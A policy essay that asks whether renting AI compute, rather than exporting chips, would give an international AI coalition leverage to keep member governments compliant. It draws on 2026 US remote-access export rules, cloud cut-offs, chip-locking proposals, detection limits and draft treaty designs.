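The Bureau of Industry and Security did not formally rescind the Diffusion Rule until 18 months later, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). This interim rule took effect on 19 November 2026, with public comments open until January. Its main purpose is to stop Chinese companies from renting chips they cannot buy.

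For years, American rules had let Chinese companies use a Malaysian firm's advanced chips remotely without a licence. Since November 2023, a company headquartered in China has needed a licence to receive such chips anywhere in the world, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) explains. But BIS had held since 2009 that supplying computing power over a network was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein.

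BIS closed the gap by controlling the chips that go into the data centre. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre supplying a "significant volume" of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in countries under an American arms embargo, including China. BIS decides applications case by case. If a data centre takes on such customers after receiving its chips, its owner or operator needs a licence too. Recommendation systems for shops and social media are exempt.

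Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022, performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a rating of about 15,800. The threshold is therefore roughly 760 H100s, a small cluster by 2026 standards. Linked data centres count together, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting the work between them.

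Data centres that already had such customers must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". BIS is thus using future deliveries as leverage over chips it can no longer withhold. The threat is serious for an operator that plans to expand, but weaker for one that has all the chips it needs. Morrison Foerster add that BIS makes "contestable" claims about the legality of earlier deployments, which could raise the risk for operators if BIS acts on them.

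The rule affected suppliers and lenders within days. Nscale, a London company that planned a US listing at a $35 billion valuation, must apply for a licence to keep renting Nvidia chips in Norway and Iceland to ByteDance, TikTok's owner. Faisal (2026), in *Nscale Must Ask Washington for a Licence to Keep Renting Nvidia GPUs*, citing Bloomberg, adds that Nscale's biggest customer once provided 73% of its revenue. According to Faisal (2026), in *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans*, four loans worth $7.8 billion to data centres serving Chinese firms were delayed, faced extra checks or lacked lenders by 25 November. Nobody had reported a cancelled deal. Banks evidently reacted to the possibility that BIS would refuse licences before it had refused anyone.

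Under a separate part of the rule, exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that buyers will pass them on. The commerce secretary can add other countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser. The rule also restores older licence requirements for groups of countries that include Kazakhstan, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. Membership of Pax Silica brought no exemption. The rule covers Singapore, a founder, which had signed the San Francisco Declaration within a day of the rule's release.

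Companies headquartered in the United States do not need a licence for the five countries, provided that the exporter files reports, which are monthly according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). This exemption makes it easier for a country such as Malaysia to rent from an American cloud company than to build its own stock of chips. It therefore pushes these countries towards the kind of access Washington can most easily withdraw, whether or not officials intended this.

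BIS also warns that it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion", which could face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower standing in the export control system. This makes access to compute a source of leverage over a government's conduct, but the rule does not define tolerating evasion, so a government would have to guess how much policing is enough.

### Yearly approvals for chip plants in China

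Samsung, SK Hynix and Taiwan's TSMC run chip plants in China that depend on American tools and parts. Their experience shows how a supplier can make access easier to revoke after granting it. When the United States restricted exports of chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022, it gave Samsung and SK Hynix, both South Korean, a one-year exemption. A year later it made them validated end users, which lets them receive listed goods without a licence for each shipment. TSMC's plant in Nanjing later gained the same status. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* extended the scheme to data centres in 2024.

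A validated end user's status has no fixed end date, but BIS can withdraw it. On 29 August 2025 it announced that Samsung and SK Hynix would lose theirs in 120 days, and within days TSMC learned that it would lose its own on the same date, 31 December. BIS said it intended to grant licences for what the existing plants needed to keep running, but not for expanding or upgrading them. It expected the change to add about 1,000 licence applications a year. The companies later received approvals covering all of 2026, so they did not have to apply for each shipment.

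The plants kept operating, so the companies lost little in the first year. Under the old status, shipments continued unless officials decided to stop them. They now need approval every year, so Washington can cut off a plant by doing nothing. A similar rule could matter a great deal in a coalition. EU governments would have found it much harder to protect Orbán if Hungary's rights had expired each year unless renewed by a vote.

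Yearly approval also has drawbacks for the supplier. Companies will hesitate to invest in a plant whose permission may lapse in months, and they have more reason to look for Chinese tools. The threat to let an approval lapse is also only partly believable. Samsung and SK Hynix make a large share of their memory chips in China, and American firms buy many of those chips, so a sudden stop would raise prices in the United States.

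### Two cloud cut-offs

A cloud provider can cut off a customer within days. The EU imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner part-owned by Russia's state oil company Rosneft, on 18 July 2025. Four days later, Nayara lost access to its Microsoft email, Teams accounts and data stored with Microsoft. It moved its email to an Indian provider and sued in the Delhi High Court, arguing that neither American nor Indian law required the suspension. Microsoft restored the services by 30 July.

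The cut-off mostly showed that a customer could lose basic services because of sanctions imposed by a jurisdiction where neither it nor its supplier was based, and that a lawsuit could restore them in about a week. It did not change Rosneft's stake in Nayara, which Nayara's managers had no power to sell.

Microsoft acted more slowly against Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit. On 6 August 2025 The Guardian and two Israeli news outlets reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands. Microsoft opened a review and announced on 25 September that it had disabled some of the cloud storage and AI services used by a unit of Israel's defence ministry. The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 had moved the data elsewhere by then. The ministry kept its other Microsoft contracts.

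A provider can therefore switch off a service quickly, but the seven-week review gave this customer time to leave. Neither case involved a large block of AI chips. Customers can easily buy email and storage from another provider, but one that suddenly lost 50,000 chips might wait a long time to find a provider with that many to spare.

### Switching off delivered chips

Some researchers want to make delivered chips revocable too, or at least traceable. The simplest idea is a registry that records who owns each advanced chip and where it is, with inspectors making spot checks. Chipmakers already keep serial numbers and sales records, and the reports the November rule requires for American companies will add some information. But a registry would have to follow chips through every resale.

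A location check could help. A trusted server sends a chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored inside it, and the server times the reply. Signals can travel at most 300 kilometres per millisecond, the speed of light, and must go there and back, so a reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres. An owner can make a chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem closer without extracting the key. The method can show roughly which region a chip is in, but not who is using it.

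An expiring licence would go further by letting the chip run only for a set period or amount of work. To continue, the chip would generate a new random number, and the licensing authority would sign a renewal containing that number. The chip would then check the signature and reset its counter. Without a renewal, it would slow down or stop. The random number would prevent the owner from reusing an old licence.

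| Mechanism | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Secret keys that let a chip prove its identity | In commercial use on recent Nvidia data-centre chips |
| Location checks | Nvidia had built optional software for customers by December 2025 |
| International chip registry | Proposed |
| Expiring licences on AI chips | Designs on paper; Intel has sold server processors with features that customers pay to unlock |

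Locks on chips are hardest to secure against an owner who has the chip in a laboratory and years to work on it. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), James Petrie proposes spreading thousands of separate locks across each chip, so that an attacker would have to defeat them all. Petrie argues that manufacturers could build the locks from standard circuits. But the millions of chips already delivered would have no locks of this kind, unless a software update could add a weaker one.

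Buyers may also refuse chips with a lock. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors or kill switches and should never have them, because hackers could exploit them. The danger is real, since one stolen signing key could shut down computers at hospitals and banks as well as the violator's. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in making this argument, because its customers would rather own a chip outright.

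A coalition would have to decide who signs the renewals. If five governments held keys and the chip needed all five signatures, any one of them could cut a member off. If one signature were enough, a single ally could keep a violator's chips running, as Hungary and Poland protected each other under Article 7. Cryptography allows a rule in between, such as three signatures out of five, but three governments would still have to be willing to withhold theirs to cut a member off.

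### What draft agreements say about violators

Several proposals for international AI agreements would use compute to enforce their rules, although governments have adopted none of them. In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an international organisation that would certify whether each country regulates AI to an agreed standard, much as aviation authorities audit each other's safety oversight. Members' own laws would ban exports of specialised chips to countries without a certificate and imports of goods made with those countries' AI. A country that lost its certificate would face both bans but keep the chips it already had.

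Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) proposes that the United States and its allies share the benefits of AI with countries that accept safety rules, and use their control of the chip supply to keep others from undermining those rules. The plan depends on the countries that make chips and chipmaking tools acting together. If one of them kept selling to a country that broke the rules, the others would lose business without denying that country much.

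The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI, published a stricter draft in 2025. It would limit the size of training runs and move all but small clusters of chips into declared facilities that inspectors could monitor. This would cover chips already delivered, but the facilities would still be in some country, whose government could expel the inspectors, as North Korea expelled nuclear inspectors in 2002. The draft allows members to respond to such cases with "protective actions", which range from trade restrictions to sabotage of AI infrastructure. The institute evidently did not expect that stopping supplies would be enough against a government that already had the chips it needed.

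## Would revocable compute keep coalition members compliant?

An AI coalition that rented computing power to its members could respond to a breach by switching the service off. The member would keep its seat but lose something it uses every day. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) suggested that early access to the latest computing power could encourage good conduct. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, lists shared AI resources as a possible incentive for states to sign. It also cites research finding that treaties worked better when they concerned trade or finance and had enforcement mechanisms.

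No coalition seems to have used rented compute to hold a member to its rules, so the evidence comes from export controls, companies, and analogies with older clubs.

### The argument

The argument that compute would keep members compliant has five premises:

1. The supplier can still take the compute away after the member has joined.
2. The member would lose a lot without it.
3. The coalition can detect breaches.
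4. The supplier will cut access for a breach, and only for a breach.
5. The cut comes before the breach has done its harm.

The first four premises fit the inequality used for the other clubs, c < p × s × L, where L is now the loss of whatever compute the supplier still controls. The inequality doesn't include timing. It shows whether a penalty deters a government from breaking the rules, but not whether it stops one that breaks them anyway.

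### Control after delivery

Rented compute meets the first premise far better than delivered chips do. In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service*, Heim and Egan point out that cloud providers can even limit each customer's usage, because they already measure it for billing. By contrast, the Institute for Security and Technology judges in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) that the conditions on Nvidia H200 chips sold to China are hard to audit or enforce once the chips are there. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* recommends renting out chips in American data centres instead of exporting them.

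But governments can also see that revocable compute gives the coalition leverage over them. Malaysia is planning a 2 billion ringgit ($494 million) AI project meant to keep national data under domestic control, and a government with that aim will not want to rent everything from abroad. The members that most want independence will probably ask to own their chips. If the coalition agrees, perhaps to persuade them to join, it gives up much of its later leverage when they enter.

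### What the member would lose

Suppose that complying costs a member 10 a year and rented compute is worth 30 a year. Suppose also that the chance of detecting a violation is 0.8, and the chance that detection leads to a cut in compute access is 0.7. These numbers are invented, as in the earlier examples.

| Member's position | Yearly loss (L) | Expected penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rents everything and has no substitute | 30 | 16.8 | complies |
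| Can replace 40% | 18 | 10.1 | just complies |
| Can replace 60% | 12 | 6.7 | breaches |
| Owns its chips, which lose a quarter of their value in the first year | 7.5 | 4.2 | breaches |

The threat therefore stops working once the member can replace a little over 40% of what it rents. Losing supplies would eventually hurt a member that owns its chips. If its chips lost another quarter of their original value each year, its expected penalty over three years would be 25.2, less than the 30 it would save by not complying. Over four years, the expected penalty would be 42, slightly more than the 40 it would save. Only a government that planned at least four years ahead would comply, and many plan only as far as the next election.

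Chinese chips are the obvious substitute for American ones. Bloomberg's *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (2026) reported in September that Malaysia was seriously considering Huawei hardware for its AI project. According to Сизов (*Малайзія розглядає чіпи Huawei для проєкту штучного інтелекту, попри попередження США*, 2026), this would be the first known case of a foreign government officially choosing Chinese AI chips over American ones. Huawei was also competing to build a data centre for Egypt's government, and the Trump administration was working on a rival bid.

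For now, Chinese compute is a limited substitute. Huawei's chips still trail Nvidia's best, and its next model, the Ascend 960, goes on sale only in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment article, adds that Chinese providers have a severe shortage of chips to export. A member that suddenly lost a large rented cluster in late 2026 would probably struggle to replace 40% of it within a year, though this is an inference from the shortage and could be out of date by 2028.

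Customers also start looking for substitutes before anyone cuts them off. Two weeks after the American rule of November 2026 on remote access, Reuters' *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips after US curbs* (2026) reported that the three companies were moving part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and services to Chinese suppliers. A coalition member such as Greece would probably look for substitutes too, but these companies are a poor guide to how far it would go, because their government wants them to buy at home.

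Open-weight models still need chips, but running a finished model for a ministry or a hospital takes far fewer than training a new one. *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), a comment from the British think tank Chatham House, argues that smaller models are becoming more valuable as people put them to specific uses. A member with a modest stock of its own chips and some downloaded models could therefore keep the services its voters would miss most, but it would lose the ability to train large models or serve many users at once.

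### Stockpiling before a breach

A government that plans to break the rules can buy chips first. While it still has access, it can also finish training the models it wants and download others. It can therefore choose to reach the 40% in the example.

The best reply is that large chip purchases are hard to hide. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how to enforce AI agreements, describes how few companies could supply a stockpile. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, and three firms make the memory that AI chips need. A coalition that counted deliveries could limit how many chips a member owns for each chip it rents.

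But counting is not enough without such a limit, because a stockpile looks just like ordinary growth until the breach. The limit would also have to be part of the terms of entry, since existing members could object, with some justification, to one added after they joined.

### Detecting a breach

How easily others notice a breach depends on what the rule forbids. Kazakhstan joined a rival organisation in public, but training a forbidden model in secret is much harder to detect.

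Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can mostly find data centres with the power of about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips or more, because these draw around 10 megawatts and need distinctive cooling plants. At 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or hotel. At 100, the facility fits in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that the 10,000 figure rests on a single analysis, and that deliberate concealment could hide larger sites. The research institute Epoch AI counted 20.2 million AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think that roughly a million would remain unaccounted for even after more tracing.

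Rented compute is easier to monitor because the provider knows how much each customer uses, though it may not know who the customer is or what the work is for. Tan notes that a renter can split a large training run between data centres and hide behind shell companies. Tan also notes that providers generally say they do not monitor what customers run, although they could.

A p of 0.8 is therefore too low for a public breach and probably too high for hidden training. If p fell to 0.5, a member with no substitutes would face an expected penalty of 10.5 and still narrowly comply. A member that could replace 40% of its compute would face an expected penalty of only 6.3.

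### Algorithmic progress

Better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips, which affects both how much a member loses when its compute is revoked and what the coalition can detect. Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of the American company Anthropic, wrote on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had dominated recent growth in model capabilities. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), his colleague Sam McCandlish said most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, often far fewer.

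On the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called this really bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute. The user Vladimir Nesov replied that McCandlish's statement covers most of the models but not all, so the strongest may have used more compute.

With a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s, in a building near the limit of what satellites can find, a government could train a model that requires 10²⁶ operations in about 290 days. This assumes each chip sustains 400 trillion operations a second, about 40% of its peak at 16-bit precision. If better algorithms cut the requirement to 10²⁵ operations, training would take about 29 days.

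Efficiency gains also shorten the effect of a cut. If efficiency tripled every year (again an invented rate), a member left with 40% of its compute would regain its old capabilities in ten months.

But the member's rivals would have moved ahead by the same factor, so it would still be behind. That would keep hurting a government that wants a competitive AI industry, and Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A government that wants one particular dangerous capability cares less about its rivals' progress, so the threat of losing compute has less effect on it every year. Most people who propose AI treaties are worried about this second kind of government.

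Regularly revising the amount of training compute that triggers oversight would help. According to Scholefield and colleagues, one proposal has states meet at least yearly to review this threshold, and some researchers would revise it every couple of months.

### Will the supplier act on a breach?

A value of 0.7 for s is high for the clubs scholars have studied, most of which let most offenders keep all their rights. If s fell below about 0.42, the member would breach even if it had no substitutes.

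Suppliers have financial reasons to hesitate before cutting off a customer. Tan reports that American cloud companies are investing more than $21 billion in AI infrastructure in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and that Chinese customers have reserved much of the region's capacity for five to seven years. A provider that drops such a customer loses years of expected income, and might face a lawsuit unless the contract lets it end service.

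If demand for chips exceeds supply, a provider that cuts off a renter can rent the same capacity to someone else within weeks. The cutoff may then cost the provider very little, much less than a manufacturer would lose by giving up a large market for good. This argument seems right while chips are scarce, but it would fail in a glut.

Retaliation is a harder objection to answer. In 2025 the United States extended its export controls to subsidiaries of restricted Chinese companies, and China responded with sweeping limits on rare earths, which American industry needs in steady supply. Few coalition members could retaliate that strongly, but some supply minerals or parts that the others need. The compute supplier would probably treat those members as leniently as the IMF's large shareholders have treated favoured borrowers.

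Tan also describes an argument that Washington can use cloud controls "only once", because China would then build its own capacity. The argument is more convincing for a permanent ban on a rival than for a brief cutoff that a member can end by complying. Still, a member that lost access for even a month would surely look for a second supplier.

### Cuts for unrelated reasons

A threat to cut off compute also deters less if the supplier might cut off a member that has complied. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that the supplier will cut a member off over something else, such as a trade dispute. Complying then protects the member less, so the expected penalty for a breach falls to p × s × 0.9 × L. For the member that can replace 40% of its compute, the penalty falls from 10.1 to 9.1, and the member breaches.

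According to Tan, the United States kept its access to Chinese rare earths partly by suspending its expanded export rules. Chatham House criticises both the Biden and Trump administrations for treating chips as a prize to restrict or trade, and concludes that US-aligned governments should be careful about relying on AI infrastructure they do not control. It says unpredictable US policy has led to the growth of national AI projects.

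Malaysia's behaviour in 2026 suggests that dependence on American chips can encourage both compliance and a search for other suppliers. In November the United States added seven firms to its trade blacklist, and Malaysia urged its data centre operators to cut ties with them, Goh (2026) reported in *US AI chip blacklist*. The operators need American chips more than they need those few customers. Two months earlier, the government had been considering Huawei despite American warnings. One person familiar with its discussions called the choice purely commercial, according to Сизов, and Wang (2026) noted in *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud* that the government had not announced a supplier. Linking its interest in Huawei to American pressure is therefore an inference, though a reasonable one.

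China also uses its exports as leverage, so a member that switched to China would exchange one risk for another. This is the supplier's best defence, and it may keep some members from switching completely. But it also gives them a good reason to buy from both, and a member with two suppliers can replace more of what either one withholds.

### Would the cut come in time?

A provider can stop a rented cluster in minutes, but deciding to stop it takes longer. Meta needed 54 days for the training run described earlier, and Microsoft took seven weeks to review its contract with the Israeli military. Even a coalition that noticed a breach on the first day of such a run would have only five days left to stop it if it took as long as Microsoft to decide. Once the run ended, the member could copy the finished model to any machine.

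Switching off compute therefore works best against a breach that needs a lot of compute for a long time, such as a year-long training project or a service with millions of users. It comes too late when a member has already passed on a chip design or published a dangerous model. The threat of losing compute might still deter such a breach, but the coalition would then depend entirely on the member deciding that the breach isn't worth the loss.

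A provisional pause would save time because the provider would stop the suspicious work at once, and the other members would then have perhaps two weeks to confirm or end the pause. A pause based on a wrong suspicion would do harm, so it should cover only the suspected cluster and leave hospitals and public services running.

### The supplier's own conduct

The threat of losing compute disciplines the countries that receive it but not the country that supplies it, and this is the largest weakness of revocable compute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) notes that most frontier AI development is centred in the United States and China. If the coalition exists to prevent dangerous AI, the most dangerous breach would probably happen in the supplying country, and no other member could switch off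 its data centres.

Outsiders also see little of what happens there. AP (2026) reported that in November 2026 the evaluation group METR found Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR had unusual access to the company, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Foreign governments would presumably learn even less.

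Some members of Pax Silica have leverage over the United States. The Netherlands could withhold ASML's chipmaking machines, and South Korea could withhold memory chips. This would slow the growth of American computing power but would not affect chips already running. Both countries also depend on the United States for much else, so they would probably do it only in an extreme case.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie and colleagues, 2025) proposes hardware that would bind the strong states too. Devices attached to AI chips would enforce a shared set of rules, and any change to the rules would need signatures from several key states or a large majority. Even the most powerful country could not easily abandon the agreement alone, though it could leave gradually by making chips without the devices.

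*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a weaker version that uses the hardware only to prove compliance. If one state cheats, the others retaliate by other means and probably stop complying themselves. This threat may deter a supplier that fears an unrestrained race, but if it fails, everyone is less safe.

The remaining option is for AI companies to restrain themselves. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November that they adopt common limits and cross each one only when they can monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomed shared measures but saw drawbacks in the one Pachocki chose. Such limits would apply to the developers whose conduct matters most, but they would be voluntary, and coalition members could not enforce them by withholding compute.

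### Designing a joint rule

Several design changes could make the threat to recipients stronger and fairer. Some appear in the literature, and others are inferences from how older clubs failed.

The coalition should publish in advance which acts lead to a cut in compute. Good triggers are things inspectors can observe, such as an undeclared cluster above a certain size or a refused inspection. This would protect members from cuts over trade disputes and prevent arguments about what the coalition's rules mean. In their research on enforcement, Koopmanschap and Barten cover detection but do not specify the response. The triggers would need updating as algorithms improve, so the coalition should also publish the procedure for changing them.

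All members except the accused would vote on whether to cut its compute, and the supplier would promise to carry out the decision and not to act alone. The second promise is harder to obtain, because American officials can now revoke a licence without asking anyone. Spreading the compute across several suppliers could make that promise believable. If a member rented a third of its capacity from each of three countries, one supplier acting alone could remove only that third, while all three together could remove everything. Chatham House favours diversification among like-minded states for a similar reason. But one reluctant supplier could then soften any penalty.

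Baker and colleagues' *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes graduated responses to a suspected breach, including clarification, investigation, temporary pauses of computing clusters and partial penalties. Smaller steps are easier to agree on, so they can carry a larger expected penalty than a complete cut. If members would almost certainly approve a cut of one half (s = 0.9), the expected penalty is 10.8, which is enough to secure compliance. If they would probably reject a complete cut (s = 0.4), the expected penalty from that cut is only 9.6.

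Access could expire each year, as the American approvals for chip plants in China do, unless the other members voted to renew it. Suppose 12 governments vote and five of them protect the accused. Five votes would be enough to block a cut that required a two-thirds majority (eight votes), but not to renew access by a simple majority (seven). Longer renewals after several clean inspections would reassure companies that invest in data centres.

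A member will comply sooner if it knows what it must do to regain access and how quickly access will return. The Republic of Congo got such terms from the Kimberley Process and met them, while the G7 gave Russia only a vague condition. A compute provider cannot restore access at once if it has rented the capacity to a new customer. To avoid this, it could rent out the idle chips on short contracts during the dispute, though it would earn somewhat less.

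These rules would do little to affect the supply of substitutes, which depends on what Huawei and others can sell. But they could slow members' search for substitutes by making cuts to their compute more predictable.

### What membership gives that compute does not

Governments join clubs partly to influence the rules. RUSI recounts that Kazakhstan's president told the Shanghai conference in July that no country should remain only a consumer of AI, and Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, has said much the same about his own country. Renting chips makes a government a customer. If it could vote on what the coalition forbids, or on when the coalition may cut off a member, it would have a reason to defend the rules that it can't get from a rental contract.

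Members can also exchange information that they would not give to outsiders, for instance about smuggling or accidents with AI systems. Tan notes that American intelligence agencies may also learn about foreign developers through American cloud providers. But cutting off a member's compute ends that source of information just when the coalition most wants it, and a member that moves to Chinese chips becomes harder to monitor. The cutoff could therefore lower p for the next breach.

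Status gives less leverage, at least against a government's core interests, as Russia's indifference to its G8 seat suggests. But it is easy to grant, and it can matter to a country that supplies minerals the others want and needs so little compute that a threat to switch off a cluster would hardly affect it.

Compute and membership work best as leverage if the coalition can withdraw one without the other. A member that lost access to its rented chips could still attend meetings, argue its case and admit inspectors, which it would have little reason to do after expulsion.
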